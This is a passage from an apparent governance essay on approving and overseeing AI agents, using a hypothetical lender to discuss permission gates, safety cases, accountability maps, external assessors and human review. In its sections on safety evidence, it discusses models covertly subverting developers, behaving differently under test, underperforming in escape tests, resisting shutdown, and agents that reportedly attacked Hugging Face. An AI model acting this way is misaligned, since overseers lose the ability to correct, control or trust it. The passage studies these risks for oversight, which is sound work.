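McCann uses Rice's theorem (1953) to argue that adding filters can never fully close the gap. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never breaking a certain policy. McCann proposes that the agent's code submit a structured request, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain account, instead of acting directly. A single gate would check the agent's permissions before carrying the request out. This check is always decidable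 because the gate reads the request and does not have to predict what a program will do.

The everyday part of the argument is convincing without a theorem. If the lender's IT staff give the agent a browser in May and the compliance staff don't revise the policy until September, the policy is wrong for four months.

Rice's theorem adds less than it appears to, because it only rules out a method that judges every program correctly. The lender has to judge one agent, and can restrict it to a few tools so that its possible actions are easy to list. McCann acknowledges that restricted systems can be decidable but are less flexible.

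The paper also calculates that if monitoring covers 99% of the pathways through which an agent can act, the chance of at least one unmonitored action reaches 63% after 100 actions (1 − 0.99^100). This assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of being unmonitored. An agent that uses only the same few monitored tools would never take an unmonitored action, and an attacker could deliberately steer another agent onto an unmonitored pathway.

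The gate has its own weakness. In the browser example, it would receive a request to open a web address containing the stolen information, and it might well do so if the agent had permission to browse. Preventing this takes a good policy, such as a list of approved addresses, and McCann says explicitly that the gate enforces whatever policy it is given, good or bad. Most firms would also have to rebuild their agent software to install the gate.

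The gate is useful for record-keeping, though, because if every action has to pass through it, its settings list everything the agent can do and its log contains everything the agent has done. The lender can get close to this without rebuilding anything by routing payments, letters and changes to customer records through systems it controls, then filling in the inventory from those systems' settings.

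### Deciding in advance which changes are acceptable

Accurate records of 23 configurations would not settle how many of them need a new approval. Re-approving every change would be slow, and re-approving none would make the original approval meaningless. The FDA faced the same problem with medical devices whose manufacturers want to keep retraining them. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022 and for which the FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices in December 2024. It works as follows:

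1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from a new make of scanner. Each change must keep the device within its intended use.
2. For each change, the manufacturer writes a protocol. This specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass, and how users will receive the update and learn about it.
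3. The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. When the manufacturer makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes the tests, the manufacturer documents and releases it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer does not release it.
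6. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

Under the plan, the device can change after approval, but only within a range that someone has already judged. But the FDA's experience is mostly with narrow systems. According to Rost, by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, of which 76% were in radiology and none used generative AI.

Two adjustments would make the method suitable for the lender's agent. A device manufacturer controls its own updates, but the lender's supplier could change the model overnight, so the lender needs a contract that keeps the old version running until it has tested the new one. The FDA's plan also covers only changes that somebody decides to make, whereas an agent's memory builds up without anyone deciding anything. The lender can clear the memory after each application, and treat a sudden change in the agent's behaviour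 as a reason for a new review. Documentation for agents therefore carries over after redesign, and the lender's two records might look like this:

| | Scoring model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | CS-04, version 3.2 | AG-01, configuration 17, with version numbers for the model, instructions and tools |
| Owner | Head of credit risk | Head of lending operations |
| Purpose | Estimate default risk for loan officers | Handle applications and repayment changes from start to finish |
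| Data | 200,000 of the lender's past loans | Supplier's training data (details unknown); reads applications, credit files and repayment records |
| Permissions | None; produces a number | Correct records, send letters, change repayment dates, release up to $10,000 per loan and $7 million a day |
| Blocked by other systems | Not applicable | Payments above the limits or to an unverified account |
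| Forbidden by instructions only | Not applicable | Promising approval before a decision |
| Memory | None | Notes on each application, which the lender clears when the case closes |
| Other agents | None | An outside firm's document-checking agent |
| Test results | Predicted 5.0% defaults; 5.2% occurred | No serious errors in 300 whole applications, with current tools and standard reasoning time |
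| Known limits | Few past loans to self-employed people; no repayment data on rejected applicants | Misreads some scanned payslips; supplier did not test it with the lender's tools |
| Changes that need no new approval | Yearly retraining on the same types of data, if it passes validation | New letter templates; supplier updates that pass the lender's 1,000-case test |
| Triggers for a new approval | New use or new type of data | New tool, permission or agent; higher limit; failed test; twice as many staff corrections in a week |
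| Log | Score and model version for each application | Every action, from the payment, mail and records systems |
| Reason for approval | Predicts defaults better than version 2 | Faster decisions; payment limits and a one-day hold keep losses small |

The lender needs its supplier's help with some of the agent's entries, and public information will often be inadequate. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards. These figures cover only public documents, so a customer with bargaining power might obtain more by contract. They also predate the summer's security incidents, which may have made developers more forthcoming.

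### From describing a system to arguing that it is safe

In the table's last row, the reason given for the scoring model is a test result that anyone at the lender can look up. The reason given for the agent includes an argument that the limits and the one-day hold will keep losses small. A reader could accept every other entry in the record and still reject this conclusion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The basic parts of a safety case are a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two.

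The lender might claim that the agent cannot pay out more than $7 million in a day. It would argue that the payment system refuses anything above that total and that the agent has no other access to money. Its evidence could include the payment system's settings, a list of the agent's credentials, and the results of tests in which staff told the agent to exceed the limit. If someone discovers that the agent's login for customer records also lets it issue refunds, the argument fails, even though the payment limit works. An inventory can't fail this way because its entries don't have to support a conclusion.

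Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died. Safety cases can be done badly. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

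*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that frontier developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of these developers excludes companies that build products on frontier models, and the lender's supplier is probably one of those companies. So even if the model's developer had an excellent safety case, someone else would have to argue that the agent is safe to use for lending.

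OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

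*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The case has to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the model during training. Another team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the developer begins a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. The dissent report is a sensible precaution against the complacency behind the Nimrod case, though the person who writes it works for the developer.

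The proposal also extends ordinary record-keeping. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. An inventory, which usually records what went into a model, would then also record where its output went, so that developers could undo any damage.

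The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The announcement describes the company's own procedures, and a safety review need not involve a full safety case.

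The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would not be a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. Part of the worry is that a team can deal with every risk on its list and still be in danger from one it did not think of. Aviation engineers face the same problem, but they can draw on decades of accidents when they write their lists.

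### Evidence that the system can distort

Unlike an aircraft wing, a frontier model might behave differently because someone is testing it. This possibility weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

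- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Evaluation awareness could undermine the claim about tests. A clean record during internal use means little unless the monitors work. Suppose assessors initially see a 10% chance that a model is attempting subversion. If their monitors would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean record reduces that probability to about 1% (0.01/0.91). If the monitors would catch it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 7% (0.07/0.97).

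There is some reason to worry about the monitors, which rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, mentions a drop in how well people can monitor this reasoning in the company's Astra-class models. Korbak had worked on finding the cause, and Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. If the drop is large, a safety case that relied on reading an earlier model's reasoning would be weaker for that model's successor, even if the text of the case stayed the same.

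Evidence about training incentives seems safer because the data and grading rules exist before the model learns from them. But other models may help prepare this evidence too, since OpenAI's guidelines suggest using AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments. Opening everything to inspectors would not fully solve the problem either, because Rost's doubts about disclosure apply even to full access to a model's weights and training logs.

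Developers can instead base the argument on what a model can reach, whatever its intentions. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it keeps frontier training cut off from the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out. These tests provide better evidence because a failed escape is easier to verify than a good motive. They become less reassuring as models improve, since a more capable model might find a gap that today's strongest models missed, or a model might not try its hardest during the test.

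The lender is in a better position with its agent, because it can make a safety case using existing methods. The claim about payments depends on settings in another system, which staff can inspect and the agent has no permission to change. The claim that the agent treats applicants properly is harder to support, but reviewers can read whole applications and judge them.

The lender's last system judges loans better than any available reviewer. The lender could still argue that payment limits cap its losses, as long as the system could not get around them. An argument that the system's refusals are fair would lack evidence, as the performance review did. If the system has full control over lending, the fairness part of the safety case needs a new concept, because no amount of documentation would supply that evidence.

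## Accountability mapping: who answers for an autonomous system

If a safety case turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain why the organisation relied on it. Organisations choose that person in advance by drawing up an accountability map, which records who decides, who acts, who checks and who answers for each AI system.

### Drawing a map and testing it

Staff begin by listing every decision about the system that could hurt someone or lose money. They then name people for each one, usually in a RACI matrix, named after its four columns. The *responsible* person does the work and the *accountable* person answers for the result. Those *consulted* give advice beforehand, and those *informed* hear about the decision afterwards. Several people can share the work, but only one should be accountable, because two accountable people can blame each other.

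The hypothetical lender's map for its scoring model might include these rows:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a new version into use | Modelling team | Head of credit risk | Validation team, compliance | Loan officers |
| Grant or refuse a loan | Loan officer | Head of lending operations | Credit risk staff, if borderline | Applicant |
| Set the largest acceptable gap in approval rates between groups | Compliance | Chief risk officer | Lawyers, a borrowers' group | Board |
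| Withdraw the model | IT operations | Head of credit risk | Head of lending operations | Board's risk committee |

A table like this is easy to fill in, but it may not show whether anyone is actually accountable. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offers a way to check in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the people to whom the actor must answer. The forum needs information about what the actor did, and it must be able to question the actor and judge the answers, which Bovens calls debate. The actor must also face possible consequences.

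Suppose the scoring model has been rejecting reliable borrowers. The board's risk committee reads the quarterly review, asks the head of credit risk why she kept the model, and can cut her bonus or replace her. This meets all three conditions for accountability. If the committee saw only a green light on a dashboard, it would have no basis for questioning her. If none of its members understood credit models, they could not judge her answers. If managers never faced consequences when their models failed, the meeting would be a formality.

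### Named managers in finance

Britain's financial regulators have the best-developed system of named owners. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks also keep a map showing how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise her personally, but only if it shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

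Regulators have already applied the regime to a manager who depended on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by Sabis, another company in its group. The move went badly, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB supervised Sabis properly, including by getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

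In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed easing the regime, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments, but they did not propose dropping personal responsibility. How the rules apply to AI is less settled. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about their firms' AI.

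Few organisations elsewhere seem to give anyone this much authority over AI. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed 351 organisations. Only 58 reported that the holder of their top AI governance role could approve or veto a system. Another 113 described the role as advisory, 56 as limited to documentation and compliance, and 39 as symbolic. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and respondents passed the survey to others, so the proportions may not hold for organisations in general. Surprisingly, 79 respondents did not know who the top AI governance role reported to, although the survey was for senior people who knew their organisation's reporting lines.

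### Builders, checkers and boards

A named owner should not be the only person who judges her own system. Large companies, especially in finance, often separate running a system from checking it with the "three lines" model. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are working. At the lender, the lines would be lending operations, the validation and compliance teams, and the internal auditors. Outside auditors and supervisors provide further checks.

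Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most advanced models should adopt the third line, an internal audit team. Besides testing models, such a team examines whether the company's whole system for managing risk works. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

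Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, which may arise because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise ineffective practices. The last limit matters most here, because a more capable system makes such practices harder to recognise.

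Outside audits were already popular with specialists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey in which 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI. Agreement with third-party audits of models reached 98%. Respondents from the companies rated the 50 practices more favourably than academics did (an average of 1.54 against 1.16, on a scale from −2 to 2). About a quarter of all respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, the company-wide approach to risk that internal auditors would examine. The researchers chose whom to invite, and agreeing did not commit respondents to anything. The leading American developers did not jointly promise outside audits until three years later.

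### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The board committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems the others report.

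The arrangement looks like the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but the internal team's position is unclear. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the team has to ensure both that controls are "operating as intended" and "that any issues are remediated". A second-line team can do both, but internal auditors normally leave repairs to others so that they do not audit their own work. The published wording also does not require the team to be independent of senior management, so a company could meet the commitment with a team whose head reports to the chief executive, without the third line that Schuett recommended.

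Four layers are reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of serious problems independently, only 0.1% get past all of them (0.1^3). If all three rely on the same monitoring software and that software misses 10%, then 10% get past. An auditor who runs separate tests therefore adds much more protection than one who reads the company's dashboards.

The accord has also begun without agreed standards. It neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard points out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet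 by the same date to review compliance. This order is awkward because auditors ordinarily check a company against existing criteria, as financial auditors do with accounting rules, and these auditors may start work a month before any criteria exist.

OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee before the accord, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is possible only if outsiders can verify them.

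### How independent are the assessors?

OpenAI's attempt at the third layer shows how much depends on the terms of the agreements. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this work supports its commitments under the accord. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help debug models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is closer to the second line than to an external audit.

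Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Thezvi sets out some real protections in Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

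The arrangements for talking to staff are weaker. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's advance approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem confidentially would probably go elsewhere, so these assessors are a poor substitute for the whistleblower contact that Schuett had in mind. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects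 to deepen the relationships.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access". thezvi concludes that the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of this promise. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is harsher. The article's most useful evidence comes from the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Better access would have given them even more to analyse. External auditors of autonomous systems will need more time and better tools as well as access.

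The accord does most for the information condition in Bovens's account, since the board committee receives reports from several sources. Debate depends on whether the directors can understand those reports. Consequences are the weakest part because nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also covers only the companies that signed, and Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

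An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. The accord could produce results a year sooner, but its text sets no frequency for audits, so a company embarrassed by its first audit can postpone the second. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law, and a year of voluntary audits would show legislators what an auditor needs. Meanwhile, companies can face consequences through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

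### When agents delegate

The agent that replaces the lender's scoring model sends payslips to an outside firm's document-checking agent. Suppose the checker misreads a payslip, the lender's agent refuses the loan, and the applicant complains. Five companies may have played a part: the lender, its supplier, the developer of the supplier's model, the document-checking firm, and the developer of that firm's model. Each can truthfully say that another company was involved. If each of the four links between them has a 95% chance of leaving a clear record of who authorised what, the whole chain can be traced only about 81% of the time (0.95^4).

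Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, propose that organisations be able to trace everything an agent does to a named person who can bear real accountability. Read literally, this requirement is easy to meet and almost useless, because the lender could write the head of lending operations' name beside all 20,000 of the agent's daily actions without her knowing anything about them.

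Naming a person for each permission works better. The lender's agent has four main permissions: correcting records, sending letters, changing repayment dates and releasing funds. The person who granted each one and set its limits can explain those decisions. The head of lending operations answers for the permissions in combination. When the agent passes work to another agent, it should include a reference to the permission it is using, and the second agent should not be able to do anything the first could not. The contract with the document-checking firm should name someone at the firm who answers for its errors.

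The agent also makes it harder to separate builders from checkers. If the lender had a second agent review the first one's work, the map would show a separate checker, but two agents running on the same model might misread the same payslip in the same way. The map should record which model each checking agent uses, and a person should check a sample of the work both agents passed.

### Owners who take the blame

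The head of lending operations cannot retrain the supplier's model or see what went into it. If the lender disciplines her whenever the model fails, Bovens's consequences formally exist, but they fall on somebody who could not have prevented the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs blame to protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Public accounts focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

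The pilots did make mistakes, and a named owner may too. The difficulty is in blaming people only for what they controlled. The reasonable-steps test in the British rules does this fairly well, as the TSB case shows. Abarca could demand evidence from Sabis even though he could not control it.

The lender can apply the same idea before anything goes wrong. For each person named on the map, it asks whether they can stop the system, narrow its permissions, refuse a new version, get information from the supplier and pay to have the system checked. The head of lending operations should be able to do all five. If only the chief executive can stop the agent, because stopping it would halt lending, that row should name the chief executive.

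### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that careful mapping can always identify someone who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Machines that learn from experience work by rules that their makers did not write and that neither makers nor operators can fully foresee. Sometimes, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed.

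The usual reply is that people can answer for creating a risk even when they cannot predict the outcome. A dog's owner who lets it off the lead knows that it may bite someone, even if she does not know whom. Similarly, the lender knew that the agent would make some bad refusals, though it could not foresee each one. The law also often makes employers pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong.

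This reply is convincing about compensation and the decision to deploy, but less so about blame for each action. If a careful lender tested the agent, limited its permissions and monitored it, and the agent still sent a cruel letter to a bereaved borrower, perhaps nobody acted wrongly. The borrower is still owed an apology and a remedy. Organisations can tolerate this gap, as they already do when a well-maintained machine breaks. They should hold the owner of the deployment decision accountable for that decision, without blaming people who did nothing wrong each time the agent makes an error.

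### Could the agent have duties of its own?

If no person deserves the blame, it may seem natural to hold the agent itself accountable. The most developed proposal for giving AI agents duties is *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their users order otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for the people they serve. The law could place duties directly on agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights.

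At the lender, a manager might tell the agent to reject everyone from a poor neighbourhood in order to exclude a racial group. A human loan officer might refuse, report the manager or at least worry about being caught. An agent that only follows instructions would do none of this, and it could reject the whole neighbourhood's applications in an hour. An agent designed to follow the law would refuse. Such agents could restore a protection that organisations get, without having to design it, from employees who have consciences and worry about their careers.

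Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn that treating the agent as accountable eliminates responsibility rather than sharing it out. They describe the result as Elish's crumple zone in reverse, because the blame moves from people to something that cannot bear it. They argue partly that accountability requires understanding how one's actions affect others, which they think agents cannot do in the relevant sense. This argument is open to challenge, because courts routinely hold companies liable even though companies have no feelings. The paper itself cites the treatment of corporations as a model for governing agents.

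However, a company has assets to lose and directors who care about losing them, while an agent has neither. If the lender gave its agent a fund of $100,000 to pay for its mistakes, and a fault cost borrowers $1 million, declaring the agent liable would limit the lender's liability to the fund and leave borrowers $900,000 short. The agent also does badly on Bovens's other conditions. It can supply records, but its explanations are unreliable, so questioning it is a weak form of debate.

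The two positions are compatible if organisations separate duties from answerability. A duty can be a standard of conduct that a developer builds into an agent and tests, which is useful even if nobody punishes the agent for breaching it. The lender could record "must refuse unlawful instructions" as a requirement for the agent, while a person answers for whether the agent meets it. Designing the agent is harder than recording the requirement, because laws conflict and lawyers disagree about what they mean. An agent that refused every doubtful instruction would be of little use, so somebody has to decide how much legal doubt justifies a refusal.

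### The lender's map for its later systems

The original map works unchanged for the scoring model. The table below shows who would act and who would be accountable once the lender moves to its agent, and later to its last system, whose judgment no reviewer can match.

| Decision | Agent | Last system, with full control of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the system | Chief executive answers to the board. **Holds** | Same. **Holds**, though the board has less evidence to judge by |
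| Grant or refuse a loan | Agent acts; head of lending operations answers. **Holds after redesign**: she reviews whole applications and can narrow permissions | System acts; she still answers. **Breaks**: nobody can judge the reasons for a refusal |
| Release funds | Agent acts; she answers. **Holds after redesign**: the payment system enforces limits | Same. **Holds** while the system cannot get around the limits |
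| Change the model | Supplier acts; she answers for accepting the version. **Breaks** if the supplier can change it without asking; a contract repairs this | Same contract. **Breaks** again if neither company can tell what a change did |
| Pass work to another agent | Agent acts; she answers. **Breaks** if the other firm has no named owner; a contract repairs this | **Breaks** if people cannot follow what the agents ask of each other |
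| Switch the system off | IT operations acts; she answers. **Holds** if she may halt lending | **Holds** only if the system accepts shutdown |

Accountability mapping therefore carries over to the agent, but only once it has been redesigned. This mostly means drawing up contracts, setting permissions and giving named people real powers, all of which the lender could do in 2026.

Naming an owner for the last system is still worthwhile because the board can ask why anyone gave full control to a system whose reasons nobody could assess. However, nobody can meaningfully debate its individual decisions. The head of lending operations can tell a rejected applicant what the system decided, but she cannot defend the decision or admit that it was wrong, because she does not know whether it was right.

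Making the lender pay regardless of fault would not solve this, because an applicant would still have to show that the refusal was a mistake. Approving a random sample of rejected applicants, as in the performance review, would not solve it either. If 30% of the sample turned out to be reliable, the lender would know that the system was turning away many good borrowers, but not which of the other rejected applicants deserved a loan. It could compensate those applicants as a group or relax its lending rules, but it could not give any one of them a justification for the refusal. The map needs a new concept for that part of accountability.

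## Approval and human oversight when reviewers cannot check everything

If nobody can justify a bad loan refusal afterwards, the lender has a strong reason to catch it beforehand. Organisations that use narrow AI try to catch mistakes in four steps. Staff test a system on cases it has not seen, and a manager approves it for a stated use. A person then checks its output before the organisation acts on it, which is called keeping a human in the loop. Every few months, reviewers reassess the whole arrangement.

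The lender's scoring model suits this routine. The validation team compares its predictions with 20,000 past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. The head of credit risk then approves the model only for estimating default risk. Loan officers spend about ten minutes on each application, reading the score alongside the payslips, and they can ignore a score that looks wrong.

NIST's framework relies on the same combination of testing and human oversight. A commentary in National Law Review points out that this works only if the overseers understand the system, tests reveal how it will behave in use, and a person decides early enough for the decision to matter. Agents weaken the first two conditions, and systems that help to build their own successors weaken the last. Even a scoring model also needs a human reviewer who is willing to disagree with it.

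### People who agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people with this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is incorrect.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

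These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the fall may come from losing useful help. But other research cited in the same paper found that incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found when working alone. Training in using AI does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the rest.

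The evidence is less uniform than these studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. The lender's loan officers are experts doing their real jobs, so they may do better than the radiologists, but the lender shouldn't assume this.

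An organisation can test how well its officers check a scoring model by giving each officer a few applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch. It can also ask officers to write down their own view before they see the score. Both changes take little extra work and fit the existing routine, so the organisation can keep using human approval for the scoring model.

### Checking 20,000 actions a day

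Spending a minute on each of the agent's 20,000 daily actions would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 reviewers. The old routine took just as long (2,000 applications at ten minutes each), so checking every action would leave the lender with as much work as it had before it bought the agent.

The checking would also be poor, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer who checks 480 actions a day will come across a fault about once every two days. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

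The lender can instead check a random sample. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 actions, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). Checking that sample takes 50 hours, or just over six reviewers working eight hours each.

This calculation assumes that a reviewer who looks at a faulty action recognises the fault. The table shows what happens otherwise.

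| Share of faulty actions that reviewers recognise | Chance that 3,000 checks reveal the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 45% | 15,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The inexperienced radiologists had a recognition rate of about 20% when the suggestion was wrong. At that rate, the lender would need 31 reviewers to get the assurance it expected from six. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile when reviewing the agent's work too, because the lender can't tell which row of the table applies without an estimate of the recognition rate.

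The rate can be low because reviewers see actions out of context, such as a refusal letter without the misread payslip behind it. The agent takes about ten actions per application, so a reviewer who reads 300 whole applications still covers about 3,000 actions and can trace each mistake to its source. However, faults may cluster in a few applications, in which case reviewing 300 applications provides less assurance than reviewing 3,000 separate actions.

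The calculation also assumes that the agent acts the same way whether or not someone is checking. If faults occurred only in unchecked actions, reviewers would find none in a sample of any size. The lender can make this assumption reasonably safe by drawing the sample at random from the payment and mail records after the agent has acted, so that nothing indicates in advance which actions a person will check.

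However, sampling finds problems late. A fault with a rate of one in 1,000 occurs about 20 times a day, and the sample would catch about three of those. The lender still wants approval in advance for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Spending ten minutes on each of the day's 100 largest payments before the money leaves takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for two people. Eight or nine reviewers in all could then approve the largest payments and check a daily sample of everything else. With this redesign, human review still works for the agent, as long as its reviewers can tell a good decision from a bad one.

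### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

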